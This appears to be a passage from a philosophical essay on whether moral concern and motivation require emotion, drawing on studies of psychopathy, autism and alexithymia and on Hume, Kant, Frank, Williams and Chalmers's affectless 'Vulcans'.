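Many participants also thought that whipping a sailor was acceptable three hundred years ago but isn't now. Funeral cannibalism in distant cultures was acceptable to 74 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when the mourners lived in Northern California. Kelly and colleagues treat this as evidence against Nichols, since cannibalism presumably disgusts people wherever it happens, though they didn't measure how disgusted anyone was.

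Some of these shifts may have occurred because changing the rule also changed what the person was doing. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is also disobeying his superiors, and trainees may have accepted rough treatment when it was a known part of the course. The figure for hitting, a standard example in research on children, is harder to explain this way. But large majorities still condemned hair-pulling, prisoner abuse and whipping when no authority forbade them. The most plausible conclusion is that distress makes a norm harder, but not impossible, for an authority to suspend.

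### Psychopathy

If feeling gives norms their hold, people who feel little guilt or sympathy should treat moral rules differently, so psychopathy is the obvious test. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described it in 1941, and *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* quotes a summary of his description that includes superficial charm, a lack of anxiety or guilt, "poverty of emotions" and a failure to plan ahead. Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, which sets the threshold at 30 out of 40.

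James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals, and published the results in 1995. The psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. They were also much less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair believed that children learn not to hurt others because other people's distress upsets them, so he had expected psychopathic offenders to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules.

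Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed. A man who hopes for release has good reason to tell a psychologist that talking in class is *always* wrong. If that is why he says it, his answers don't show whether he can tell the difference. The choice of acts was also odd because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, the experimenters were asking imprisoned murderers about playground misbehaviour.

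In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl corrected the first flaw. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong only because of a rule or convention, and asked them to identify those acts, so calling everything seriously wrong no longer helped anyone make a good impression. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

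This is much better evidence than Blair's about what psychopathic offenders know. But an offender could sort the acts correctly without thinking that the norms bind him, just as an anthropologist can learn which taboos a community regards as sacred without thinking that any of them bind her.

The wider evidence on moral judgement supports the same conclusion. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Instead of the moral/conventional task, these studies used either dilemmas like the footbridge or tests of how maturely people reason about problems like the stolen drug. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at r = 0.14, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03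 in unpublished ones.

Marshall and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link in studies that asked which considerations people thought *relevant* to right and wrong. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone got hurt (r = −0.26). The correlation is still modest, but asking people what is relevant comes closer to measuring concern than asking them for the right answer to a dilemma.

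*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) tried to separate judgement from choice by asking 102 students, for a set of dilemmas, both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The study relied on questionnaires given only to students, and sacrificing one person to save more lives isn't clearly wrong. Still, this is the pattern we would expect if a lack of feeling left people's moral judgements intact but made those judgements influence their choices less.

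A 2020 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopathy impairs moral judgement. But according to a study written in response, excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology (2022), the review covered only traditional dilemmas, which have the same ambiguity as the footbridge case. A newer method called the CNI model separates concern for the greater number from disregard for a norm and from mere readiness to act, by varying whether breaking the norm does more good than harm and whether the norm forbids or requires action. With this method, people with more psychopathic traits do seem less sensitive to moral norms.

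They might be less sensitive because they misunderstand what society expects, or because they don't share its standards. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

### Missing feeling or faulty reasoning?

According to the emotional interpretation, psychopathic people know that hurting others is wrong, but this knowledge has little effect on them because they don't feel the guilt and sympathy that other people do.

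Rationalist philosophers think psychopathic people behave immorally because their practical reasoning is impaired. Jeanette Kennett argues that they are insensitive to reasons in general, including reasons to look after themselves. They abandon jobs on a whim and wreck plans they cared about the week before. Heidi Maibom similarly traces their immorality to narrow attention and poor planning. Someone who soon loses track of his own aims, or can't connect them to the steps they require, will be just as bad at keeping a promise. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May argues that because psychopathy involves defects of both feeling and reasoning, it can't show that moral judgement depends on feeling.

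Experiments on attention give the rationalists some support. Joseph Newman and colleagues (2010) warned prisoners that they might receive electric shocks and measured how strongly they startled. Psychopathic prisoners showed a normal fear response when their task drew their attention to the warning signal, but a weak one when they concentrated on something else. In a brain-imaging study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013), psychopathic offenders responded less than other people to films of one hand hurting or caressing another, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. So at least some of the missing feeling may result from where psychopathic people direct their attention.

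But we still need to explain why a person who can feel for others when asked usually doesn't bother. Some of what psychopathic people do also fits badly with the idea that they have trouble planning. *When empathy leads to aggression* (2025) notes that they often hurt others in a calculated way, through manipulation or deceit, while fully aware of the harm. An eighteen-month fraud, for example, requires sustained attention and a lot of planning.

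Several findings would help decide between the two readings. If people who are callous but patient and well organised treat others as badly as impulsive psychopaths do, poor planning can't be the main cause. If training people to attend more widely made them kinder, without first changing what they felt, that would favour the rationalists. Researchers could also follow young children to see whether a lack of guilt comes before or after the problems with attention.

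Studying the components of psychopathy separately would also help, since two people with the same total score may have very different problems. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the four facets of Hare's checklist were related to moral decisions in opposing ways, which could explain why studies of total scores disagree. Marshall and colleagues mention an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which impulsive and antisocial traits went with less advanced moral reasoning, while shallow emotion went with more advanced reasoning. If larger studies confirmed this, it would suggest that people can reason well about morality without much feeling, though it wouldn't show whether they act on their conclusions.

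The two readings may also be harder to separate than either side assumes, because guilt can itself make people more far-sighted.

### Frank on guilt and temptation

The economist Robert Frank explains how in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People and other animals tend to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. A simple formula captures this, with delay measured in days:

present value = amount / (1 + delay)

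Suppose a shopkeeper can overcharge a regular customer today and gain 30. She will find out in three days and stop coming, which will cost him 100. Because the loss is three days away, it counts today as only 100/(1 + 3) = 25, which is less than 30, so he is tempted to cheat. But if cheating would also make him feel an immediate pang of guilt as bad as losing 10, the gain is only 20, and he charges her the right price, as he would with any pang worse than losing 5.

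The formula also explains why good intentions fail. The evening before, the gain is a day away and counts as 30/2 = 15, while the loss is four days away and counts as 100/5 = 20. So the shopkeeper goes to bed meaning to be honest, but changes his mind in the morning although he has learned nothing new. Guilt keeps him to the plan he made when he was thinking clearly. Without it, he would look both dishonest and bad at planning, as psychopathic people do.

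A shopkeeper who took only a tenth off the value of things for each day's delay would value the loss at about 73 and be honest without guilt. Guilt makes up for impatience here, and an agent without that fault wouldn't need it. Emotion may make up for other weaknesses too. Alarm helps people who can attend to only a few things at once, and anger helps those who would otherwise be too timid or lazy to object. When humans can't do something without emotion, we need to ask whether the task requires emotion or whether emotion makes up for a human weakness.

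Patience isn't always enough, however. If the customer would never find out, cheating brings no later loss, so even a perfectly patient shopkeeper gains by it. To stay honest, he would need a pang of guilt worth more than 30 or some concern for the customer.

Frank's theory is mostly about cases like that of two people who start a business together. Each could steal from it without being caught, so each wants a partner who wouldn't steal even then. If a disposition to guilt shows in someone's face and manner, honest people can find each other and do better than cheats. In a 1993 experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before each chose privately whether to cooperate or to profit at the other's expense. The strangers predicted each other's choices better than chance. But a partner needs good evidence of how someone will choose, and an agent that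 could provide it by other means wouldn't have to show guilt.

Anger works in a similar way. If a supplier cheats the shopkeeper out of 50 and going to court would cost 200, a calculating shopkeeper doesn't sue, and other suppliers learn that they can cheat him. A shopkeeper with a known temper sues anyway and loses money, but he is cheated less often. As Kauppinen explains, the anger protects him only because it doesn't respond to short-term incentives. People also get angry on behalf of others. In experiments, they pay to have money taken from someone who has kept most of a windfall and left a stranger with almost nothing. Such anger is a large part of how norms come to protect people who can't protect themselves.

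The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives an argument that doesn't depend on impatience. In *Craving the Right* (2011), she holds that a rational person can set aside even a strong reason, giving it no weight in her decision. Someone moving to Rome, for example, can decide not to learn Italian first, despite having excellent reason to, without being irrational. Emotion keeps people from treating moral reasons as optional in this way by making them uncomfortable to ignore. If Greenspan is right, even a perfectly patient agent would need something to keep it from setting moral reasons aside. It is less obvious that this would have to be a feeling rather than a settled policy of never doing so.

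### After the wrong is done

Guilt also matters when deterrence has failed. Suppose the shopkeeper did overcharge his customer, and she never noticed. *The Moralizing Effect* (2023) explains that psychologists distinguish guilt, which is about what a person has done, from shame, which is about the person himself. Guilt tends to make people repair the damage, while shame tends to make them avoid others. A shopkeeper who felt guilty would probably admit the overcharge and return the money, while one who felt ashamed might hide in the back room when she came in.

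Now imagine a shopkeeper who feels no emotion but keeps a careful record of his wrongs. He records the overcharge and then, following a strict policy, tells the customer, refunds her, and changes whatever made the wrong possible. She gets her money back sooner than she would from most people who feel guilty, who may spend weeks working up the courage to tell her.

His policy could also be fairer in one respect. Ilona de Hooge and colleagues (2011) made participants feel guilty towards one person and then let them divide money or goods among that person, someone else and themselves. The guilty participants were more generous to their victim, but largely at the third person's expense. Under a good policy, the wrongdoer would make amends at their own expense.

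The customer may still want more than a refund, since companies often refund people while denying that they did anything wrong. In Kauppinen's account of how guilt evolved, guilt is a response to the resentment of the person wronged. The guilty partner takes up her point of view and accepts that he would resent the same treatment. An apology acknowledges this. The keeper of the record could acknowledge it too, if he recorded more than sums of money. He could write that he had no right to treat her that way, accept her complaint as justified, and give her interests more weight from then on. The words wouldn't be empty if they changed how he treated her when nobody was checking.

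She might doubt that he meant them. Guilt hurts, and visible pain is some evidence that his apology isn't just a way to keep her as a customer. Giving up something he valued, or keeping to his new prices through a bad year, would also be evidence.

The right policy is harder to identify when repair is impossible. If the shopkeeper leaves a cellar door open and a delivery boy falls and dies, the shopkeeper can confess, pay the family and fit a lock. His policy then requires nothing more, and he could mark the entry as closed. Most of us would find that chilling, and the boy's parents surely would. He could instead keep the entry open for good, visit the parents every year if they wanted him to, and never again treat an unlocked door as a minor matter. Some parents would accept this as taking their son's death seriously. Others would also want to know that he had lost sleep over it.

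## Whether reason and duty can replace feeling

The shopkeeper who felt no guilt kept visiting the dead boy's parents because his policy required it. He must have had some reason to adopt that policy, and it can't have been pity. Perhaps he recognised that the parents' loss gave him a reason to do something for them, and acted on it. Kant's ethics allows for this, but David Hume had argued, about half a century before Kant's main works on ethics, that it is impossible.

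### Hume's argument

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can't get anyone to act without help. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason does only two things. It works out how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, and it discovers facts, especially about causes and effects.
2. Arithmetic moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes.
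3. Facts about causes and effects move nobody by themselves either. We care what causes what only if we already want or fear one of the effects.
4. So reason alone never moves anyone to act. A "passion", Hume's word for emotions and desires alike, has to do that.
5. Moral judgements do move people, so they can't come from reason alone.

The passer-by at the pond can use reason to discover that the child will drown unless she wades in. On Hume's view, she will go in only if she already wants the child to survive, out of kindness for example. If she doesn't want this, she hasn't made a mistake in reasoning. Hume thought that someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without being unreasonable.

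A calm rescuer doesn't contradict Hume's theory, because Hume believed that some passions, including kindness to children, cause so little disturbance that we know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. This may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a Humean can attribute an act to a calm passion whenever someone acts without noticeable feeling.

Modern Humeans often require something weaker than a passion. Heidi Maibom's *Feeling for others* describes their theory as requiring a belief and a "pro-attitude", which could be a plain desire, for a reason to act. Thomas Nagel replied to Humeans in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that whoever acts must in some sense want to, but that this desire may itself result from recognising a reason. The passer-by wants to get into the water because she sees that the child needs her to, and she didn't have to want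 to beforehand.

Kantians reject the first step of Hume's argument. They think we can also use reason to work out what to do, and that "I must get that child out" can be a conclusion we reach this way. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1986 that Hume leaves this out of his list of what reason does without showing that it is impossible. If there are rational principles about what to do, a fully rational person will act on them, just as she will believe what follows from her evidence. To refute the Kantians, Hume would have to show that there are no such principles.

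Kant tries to ground duty in reason through the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could also will everyone to follow. He applies it to a man who is doing well, sees other people struggling and decides not to help them. Kant admits that humanity could survive if everyone did this. But the man has aims of his own and will sometimes need help with them, so he can't consistently will that nobody ever helps.

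A Humean will notice that this argument relies on the man's own wants. It is also an odd basis for concern, since the struggling people matter mainly as a reminder that he might struggle too. Another of Kant's formulations requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means, which makes the struggling person herself the reason to help. But on this formulation it is harder to show that ignoring her is irrational as well as callous.

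### The man who lost his sympathy

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who has always liked helping people. Then the man becomes so absorbed in his own sorrow that he loses all sympathy for others. He makes himself help them anyway, only because he ought to. Kant thinks that his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Friedrich Schiller made fun of this idea in a verse about a man who enjoys helping his friends and worries that he isn't virtuous. He is told to learn to despise them, and then do his duty with disgust. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, Emotion and Autism*, observes that modern Kantians often answer the picture of Kant as a "cold hearted rationalist" by finding a place for emotion in his theory. They can draw on *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where Kant says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate compassion, in a passage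 quoted by Bollard (2013) in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*. He says we shouldn't avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful feelings, because nature gave us those feelings to do "what the representation of duty alone might not accomplish". So Kant himself thought that the idea of duty sometimes isn't enough to make people help.

The man in the *Groundwork* has feelings too. He is miserable, much like the depressed mother who gets up at six to make her children's lunches. He also feels what Kant calls respect, or "reverence" in some translations, which comes with duty itself. Unlike sympathy, which is a response to another person's suffering, respect comes from recognising what morality requires. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant describes respect as partly painful, since the moral law humbles our self-conceit, and partly uplifting,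 since the law comes from our own reason.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant defines moral feeling as a susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure at the thought that our actions agree or conflict with duty. He says that we need it to be aware of duty as a constraint, and that a human being who had none would be "morally dead". The man in the *Groundwork* has lost his sympathy but not his moral feeling, so his example shows at most that people can help others without sympathy, not that they can do so without any feeling.

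### Whether respect does any work

If the feeling of respect only accompanies the recognition of duty, and does not itself move us to act, then reason can replace feeling. Kant's texts support both this reading and the reading that the feeling does move us, and his interpreters disagree. Andrews Reath argued in 1989 that recognizing the moral law moves a person to act, and that the feeling is an effect of this recognition. Richard McCarty replied in 1993 that in human beings the recognition works through the feeling, which has to be strong enough to outweigh the person's other desires.

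Suppose a drug took away the sorrowful man's respect but left his understanding intact. On Reath's reading he would still help, while on McCarty's he would know that he ought to help but would not do it.

Nobody has run this experiment. Studies of patients with vmPFC damage come closest, and they seem to support McCarty's view, since these patients often know what is right but make less effort for other people. Maibom draws a different lesson from people with frontal lobe damage, arguing that someone can be motivated not to harm others without being able to feel empathy or sympathy. She suggests that other considerations can hold a person back, such as a fear of harming himself or a reluctance to add to a cycle of violence. But fear is a feeling too, and patients with vmPFC damage can still get angry at an unfair offer. Studying them can therefore show how people act without much sympathy,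 but not whether recognition moves anyone by itself.

Another kind of rational being might not need respect. Kant says in the second *Critique* that we can't attribute respect to a supreme being, or to any being without sensibility, the capacity to be affected in ways that produce feelings and inclinations. Such a being would have no inclinations to resist the moral law, so nothing in it would need humbling. Respect would then be like the guilt that kept the impatient shopkeeper honest, a remedy for a weakness that other agents may not have.

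This is difficult to reconcile with Kant's unmoved knowers, who also lack pleasure and displeasure. One possible explanation is that the knowers would have lost even the purely intellectual pleasure that Kant allows for in his lectures on metaphysics, which a supreme being could still have. Another is that he gave the knowers unlimited knowledge of objects, which isn't the same as practical reason. Only the second explanation would allow a being with no affect of any kind to act from duty.

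### Kennett on autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that moral thinking in autistic people supports Kant over Hume. As Bollard sets out the argument, many people attribute the moral indifference of psychopathic people to a lack of empathy, but autistic people also lack empathy and aren't morally indifferent, so that can't be the explanation. Kennett concludes that psychopathic people lack the "reverence for reason" that autistic people have.

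One of Kennett's examples comes from the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who once met someone sobbing hysterically with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset, and could work out that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but didn't know what to do, and the person was too upset to answer questions. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as a plain concern to do the right thing, which Sinclair had to pursue by reasoning because Sinclair couldn't tell by empathy what to do.

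Bollard objects that Sinclair could have had any of three motives. Sinclair may have wanted to do what is right, whatever that is, or to do what people normally do when someone cries, since many autistic people try hard to pass as non-autistic. Or the tears may have upset Sinclair, who then wanted to comfort the person. Sinclair would have faced the same puzzle about what to do in each case, so we can't tell from the story which motive Sinclair had.

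Her main objection is that the argument doesn't distinguish between two kinds of empathy, knowing what others feel and being affected by it. Psychopathic people usually know what others feel but aren't much affected by it, while autistic people often have trouble knowing but respond once they do. In an experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they reacted and offered comfort as often as the other children. Sinclair described the problem as "not understanding rather than not caring".

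Many autistic people describe a "hyperempathy" so overwhelming that they shut down, according to *Autism and anaesthesia*, a guide for clinicians. An onlooker could easily mistake this for coldness. Other people also seem to be worse at reading autistic people's emotions. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), members of the general public watched videos of people recounting emotional events and found it harder to follow the changing emotions of the autistic speakers.

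### Alexithymia

Many autistic people have difficulty with feelings, but often because of a separate trait called alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. It affects about one in ten people overall and roughly half of autistic people. Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010) tested whether alexithymia accounts for autistic people's apparent lack of empathy in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*.

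The researchers recruited 18 autistic men and 18 other men with similar levels of alexithymia, and scanned each man's brain while someone close to him received painful stimulation. A symbol showed when the pain came, so he didn't have to read a face. In both groups, men with more alexithymia showed a weaker response in the left anterior insula, a region involved in representing bodily feelings. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference. An earlier study had relied on what people said about their own empathy, which is a poor guide if they can't identify their feelings. Brain scanning avoids that problem. But a response in the insula is at most evidence that someone shares a feeling, and people can share a feeling without being concerned about the person who has it.

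Later results are mixed. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites a study by Shah and colleagues in which an autism diagnosis predicted empathy better than alexithymia did. In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, Kimmig, Burger and colleagues (2024) asked 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults to imagine a friend or a stranger in various emotional situations, and found less affective and cognitive empathy in the autistic group. They scored empathy by how closely people's answers followed those of non-autistic people, so someone who felt strongly but differently could have got a low score. But a check against the autistic participants' own averages gave broadly similar results.

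Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, gave questionnaires to 713 Chinese students with no history of mental illness. Those with more autistic traits reported more personal distress at others' suffering (r = 0.28) and slightly less empathic concern (r = −0.13). The second correlation is too weak to suggest a lack of empathy, since it accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in empathic concern between students.

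Two studies looked at moral judgement itself. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) gave 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults dilemmas like the footbridge case and asked whether they would carry out the harmful act. The two groups gave similar answers. Within the autistic group, people with more alexithymic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, apparently because they felt less empathic concern for the victim. People with more autistic traits were less willing, apparently because the situation caused them more personal distress. Those who scored higher on a non-verbal reasoning test also tended to refuse, and Patil and colleagues suggest that they were reasoning their way to a firm rule against harm. This last finding fits Kennett's view, but it was statistically borderline, and 15 people are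 far too few for such a complicated analysis.

Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, offer her more support. They compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. According to Patil and colleagues' account of the study, alexithymia predicted the moral judgements of the non-autistic participants but not those of the autistic ones, which suggests that the autistic participants relied less on their emotions when judging. This result doesn't show what moves them to act on their judgements.

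### What is left of Kennett's argument

Kennett needed a group of people who have moral concern but little empathy of either kind. Autistic people as a group aren't like that. Some individuals may be, but nobody has identified them and studied how they treat others.

Explicit reasoning can still help a person notice and understand much of what someone else needs. Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist, describes a mental library of "videotapes" of how people have behaved, which she replays to predict what someone will do. She uses it to work out what other people pick up at a glance. But Bollard points out that Grandin may build her library because she wants the world to make more sense, not out of duty.

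Elisa Aaltola argues that affective empathy is central to moral agency. *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, a Finnish review of her later book, describes her model as a set of rings, with affective empathy at the core, reason and the other forms of empathy around it, and, on the outside, a reflective empathy that brings them all together. Autistic people fit this model well if their affective empathy is intact. People who have lost affective empathy but still reliably act for others from principle, like Kant's sorrowful man, are harder to fit into it.

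Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that someone can be a moral agent without much empathy, but denies that reason is what motivates them. She thinks many autistic people care passionately about order, and that this feeling attaches them to moral rules. Scholten van Aschat (2025) reports in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’* that Maibom replied that McGeer's autistic agents use reason to decide which ends are worth pursuing, so her theory is really a rationalist one. Scholten van Aschat suspects that the same is true of other theories that base morality on feeling, and that the feeling they add may be redundant. But choosing an end is different from being moved to pursue it, since someone can decide to write a difficult letter and then put it off.

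McGeer's reply also raises a worry about whether such a person is concerned for others. Slides from Autscape, a conference run by and for autistic people, quote her suggestion that some autistic people may be acting on "their need to abide by whatever rules they have been taught", and object that this seems wrong. The charge would be serious if true, because someone who gives up his seat to a pregnant woman only to keep the world orderly is not concerned for her.

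### One thought too many

Philosophers have made a similar charge against everyone who acts from duty. In a 1976 essay, Bernard Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. We might expect, and she might reasonably hope, that he would save her simply because she is his wife. If he also has to reflect that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, Williams says, he has "one thought too many".

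Michael Smith developed the point in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that good people care directly about things like honesty and the welfare of their children and friends. In his view, someone who cares only about doing what is right, and about his friends only because that is right, has a moral "fetish".

Caring about doing right and caring about a person can produce the same behaviour for years, but a change of belief affects them differently. Suppose a man is sitting with a dying neighbour when a philosopher persuades him that he has no duty to be there. If he cared only about doing right, he would now have no motive to stay, but if he cared about the neighbour, he would stay, or at least be sorry to go.

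A defender of duty can reply that seeing a reason needn't involve thinking about morality. Field (2021), in *Moral Appraisal For Everyone*, uses the term moral reasons "de re" for the features that make an action right or wrong, such as the unkindness of an insult. For the passer-by at the pond, the reason is that the child is drowning. If she sees this as a reason to wade in, she is thinking about the child and the water. "I ought to" describes how strongly the child's need bears on what she does, and isn't something else she has to care about. On this account, reason can direct her attention to the right object, the child, without help from sympathy.

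The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman argues that duty can also serve as a limit on what we do from other motives. A conscientious man helps a friend out of affection, but he wouldn't do it if it were wrong. Suppose he sees the friend struggling to carry a heavy painting out of the back door of a museum. He wants to help out of affection, but his sense of duty stops him. Most of us would want our friends to consider whether helping is wrong, and doing so isn't one thought too many.

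Smith's charge also seems unfair to people who don't know what to do. Sinclair wanted to help the sobbing person before knowing how. Kennett calls this a concern to do the right thing, which sounds like the motive Smith criticises. But Sinclair may have been trying to find out what would help *this person*, which isn't fetishistic. Field argues that neuroatypical people are a problem for theories that judge agents by which moral reasons they respond to, and that we should instead ask what we can reasonably expect of each agent. Someone who has to rely on a rule because he can't read a face may be doing the best he can for the other person.

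Kant's sorrowful man is a harder case. Kant stresses that other people's troubles don't move him and that he helps only from duty. If this means that their needs interest him only as occasions for doing his duty, Smith's charge applies to him. If it means that he sees their needs as reasons to help even though he feels nothing about them, he has something close to moral concern. Kant's text allows the second reading but doesn't require it.

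### The curse

One thought experiment removes more feeling than Kant did. A curse prevents you from having any positive or negative feeling, so nothing hurts, excites, worries or interests you. You can't lift the curse, and you can't die, because your body repairs itself whatever happens to it. Everyone else's feelings are normal. When you see someone laughing, you know that she feels good, but you can no longer remember what that is like. What do you do?

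The author uses the philosopher Michael Huemer's list of four kinds of motivation: appetites, emotions, prudence and impartial reasons. The curse removes the first two and leaves very little for prudence to protect. The author guesses that at least some people would then help others, because nothing else would seem worth doing, and suggests that an artificial agent could be in the same position.

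Cursed people are nearly the same as Kant's unmoved knowers, yet Kant expected his knowers to be indifferent to everything. The two verdicts can't both be right unless the cases differ in some further way. One difference is that the cursed person grew up with sympathy and guilt, and she may have kept the habits and convictions they gave her. If she helps, that counts against the constitutive reading of the claim that emotion makes things matter, but not against the causal reading.

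It is also unclear whether she would act morally if every other motive were taken away. She will if seeing a reason has even slight power to move her, since nothing competes with it, but otherwise she will sit where she is. Laplane's patients, who might sit idle for hours, show that a person with nothing to do doesn't necessarily find something. A Humean can add that our own sympathy influences how we imagine the curse. We picture lonely and frightened people, feel that their troubles would still be worth relieving, and attribute this judgement to someone who can't feel it.

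The author also asks what you would do if you noticed you had begun to enjoy harming people. Most of us hope we still wouldn't harm them, which suggests that we don't behave well just for the pleasure of it. But Hume never said that we do. On his view, a kind person's desire for others to be well is a passion whether or not she enjoys acting on it.

Even if the cursed person does help, her case is an easy test, because the curse has removed nearly every reason she might have had not to. She can wade into a freezing pond without minding the cold or the danger to her life, and there is nothing she would rather be doing. Kant's sorrowful man, by contrast, has to overcome his own misery before he can help anyone.

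## Whether desire or will can supply concern without affect

The cursed person might never move from where she sat, because the curse had left her with nothing she wanted. A philosophical Vulcan, an imagined being that is conscious and thinks but has no affect at all, does want many things. It differs from the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, who have emotions and learn to control them. Chalmers supposes that it might still aim to advance science, help the people around it or further its own career, though it feels no pleasure when it succeeds and no disappointment when it fails.

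Chalmers uses Vulcans to argue about moral status. But if his description of them makes sense, a being could devote its life to other people without feeling anything for them.

### Aldebaranians and Phenumb

Galen Strawson imagined similar creatures, the Aldebaranians, in *Mental Reality* (1994). They have beliefs, sensations and thoughts, but no affect. They also have "M states", which combine with their beliefs to make them move about as if they were pursuing goals. *Galen got there first* (2005), a blog post, quotes Strawson's description of M states as "functionally very similar to states that we normally think of as desire states". Strawson didn't think they were desires, because he held that a creature incapable of affect couldn't have genuine conscious desires.

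In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), Peter Carruthers imagined a man called Phenumb who feels pain like anyone else, but feels no satisfaction when he gets what he wants and no disappointment when he doesn't. Phenumb still believes his goals were worth achieving, and when he fails, he still wishes he had succeeded.

Carruthers argues that the basic way to harm someone psychologically is to thwart her desires, whatever sensations she has. He points to patients on certain kinds of morphine, who say that their pain feels the same as before but no longer bothers them. So minding a pain is different from having the sensation. But minding may still involve affect, because the unpleasantness may be what the morphine took away.

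Strictly, Chalmers removes only *conscious* affect from his Vulcans, so they could still have unfelt states that do everything fear and pity do. The thought experiment would then test whether emotions have to be felt. To test whether concern needs emotion at all, we have to remove the unfelt states as well.

### Wanting something because it is important

Chalmers borrows a distinction between two kinds of desire from the philosopher Melinda Vadas. An affective desire comes from feeling, as when someone wants a good dinner because she will enjoy it. A non-affective desire comes from a judgement about value, as when she wants to advance science because she thinks science is important. Vulcans have only non-affective desires, but they believe their goals are worth pursuing and do what they think will achieve them, as we normally expect of someone with a desire. Chalmers adds that people do many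 mundane things without associated affect.

That last point is weaker than it looks. A man may feel nothing as he takes the bins out, but he does it to avoid a smell he would strongly dislike.

The main opposition comes from affective theories of desire. Strawson's version is roughly that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased if you believe you have it, or displeased if you believe you don't. Declan Smithies improves on this in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, using the example of a woman who saw an odd sport on television years ago and would like to watch it again. She likes not knowing whether she ever will, and would lose interest if she found out either way. So she wants to see the sport but isn't disposed to be pleased at the news that she will. She does, however, take pleasure in the thought of watching it. Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something is to be disposed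 to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine its absence. On either version, Vulcans don't desire anything, because they feel neither pleasure nor displeasure.

Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, complains that Strawson hardly argues for his link between wanting and pleasure. Smithies does, and one of his arguments is about how we know our own desires. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining it and noticing how you feel, without having to watch what your hand does. This is plausible for wine, but not all desires have to be discovered this way. A Vulcan couldn't use this method, but she could find out whether she wanted to finish an experiment by asking herself whether it was worth finishing, as people often do.

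Smithies's other main argument uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want music or news, and he doesn't enjoy turning radios on. Smithies argues that this state gives him no reason to turn them on, whereas a real desire always gives at least some reason to pursue its object. Smithies concludes that radioman has a motivation but not a desire, because he takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio playing. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss similarly argue that desires give us reasons only because they dispose us to feel attraction or aversion.

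Chalmers replies that a Vulcan is not much like radioman, because she believes that what she is doing is important. In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that such a belief can't add any justification of its own. If it is unjustified, it can't justify anything else, and if it is justified, it only passes on the reasons that support it. Chalmers thinks this argument proves too much, because it would seem to leave mathematical beliefs without support too. Beliefs about value could be supported by intuitions, or by how well they fit together, as mathematical beliefs perhaps are.

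Smithies is willing to say that someone who does his duty without taking pleasure in it, or even in the thought of it, has no desire to do it and acts only because he believes it is right. He also says that his theory is compatible with moral reasons that don't depend on what anyone desires. Given these concessions, a Vulcan who helps her neighbour could be acting on her belief that he needs help, and his need could be a good reason, even if "desire" is the wrong word for what moves her. Smithies concludes that nothing is good or bad *for the Vulcan*, but her concern would be about what is good or bad for her neighbour.

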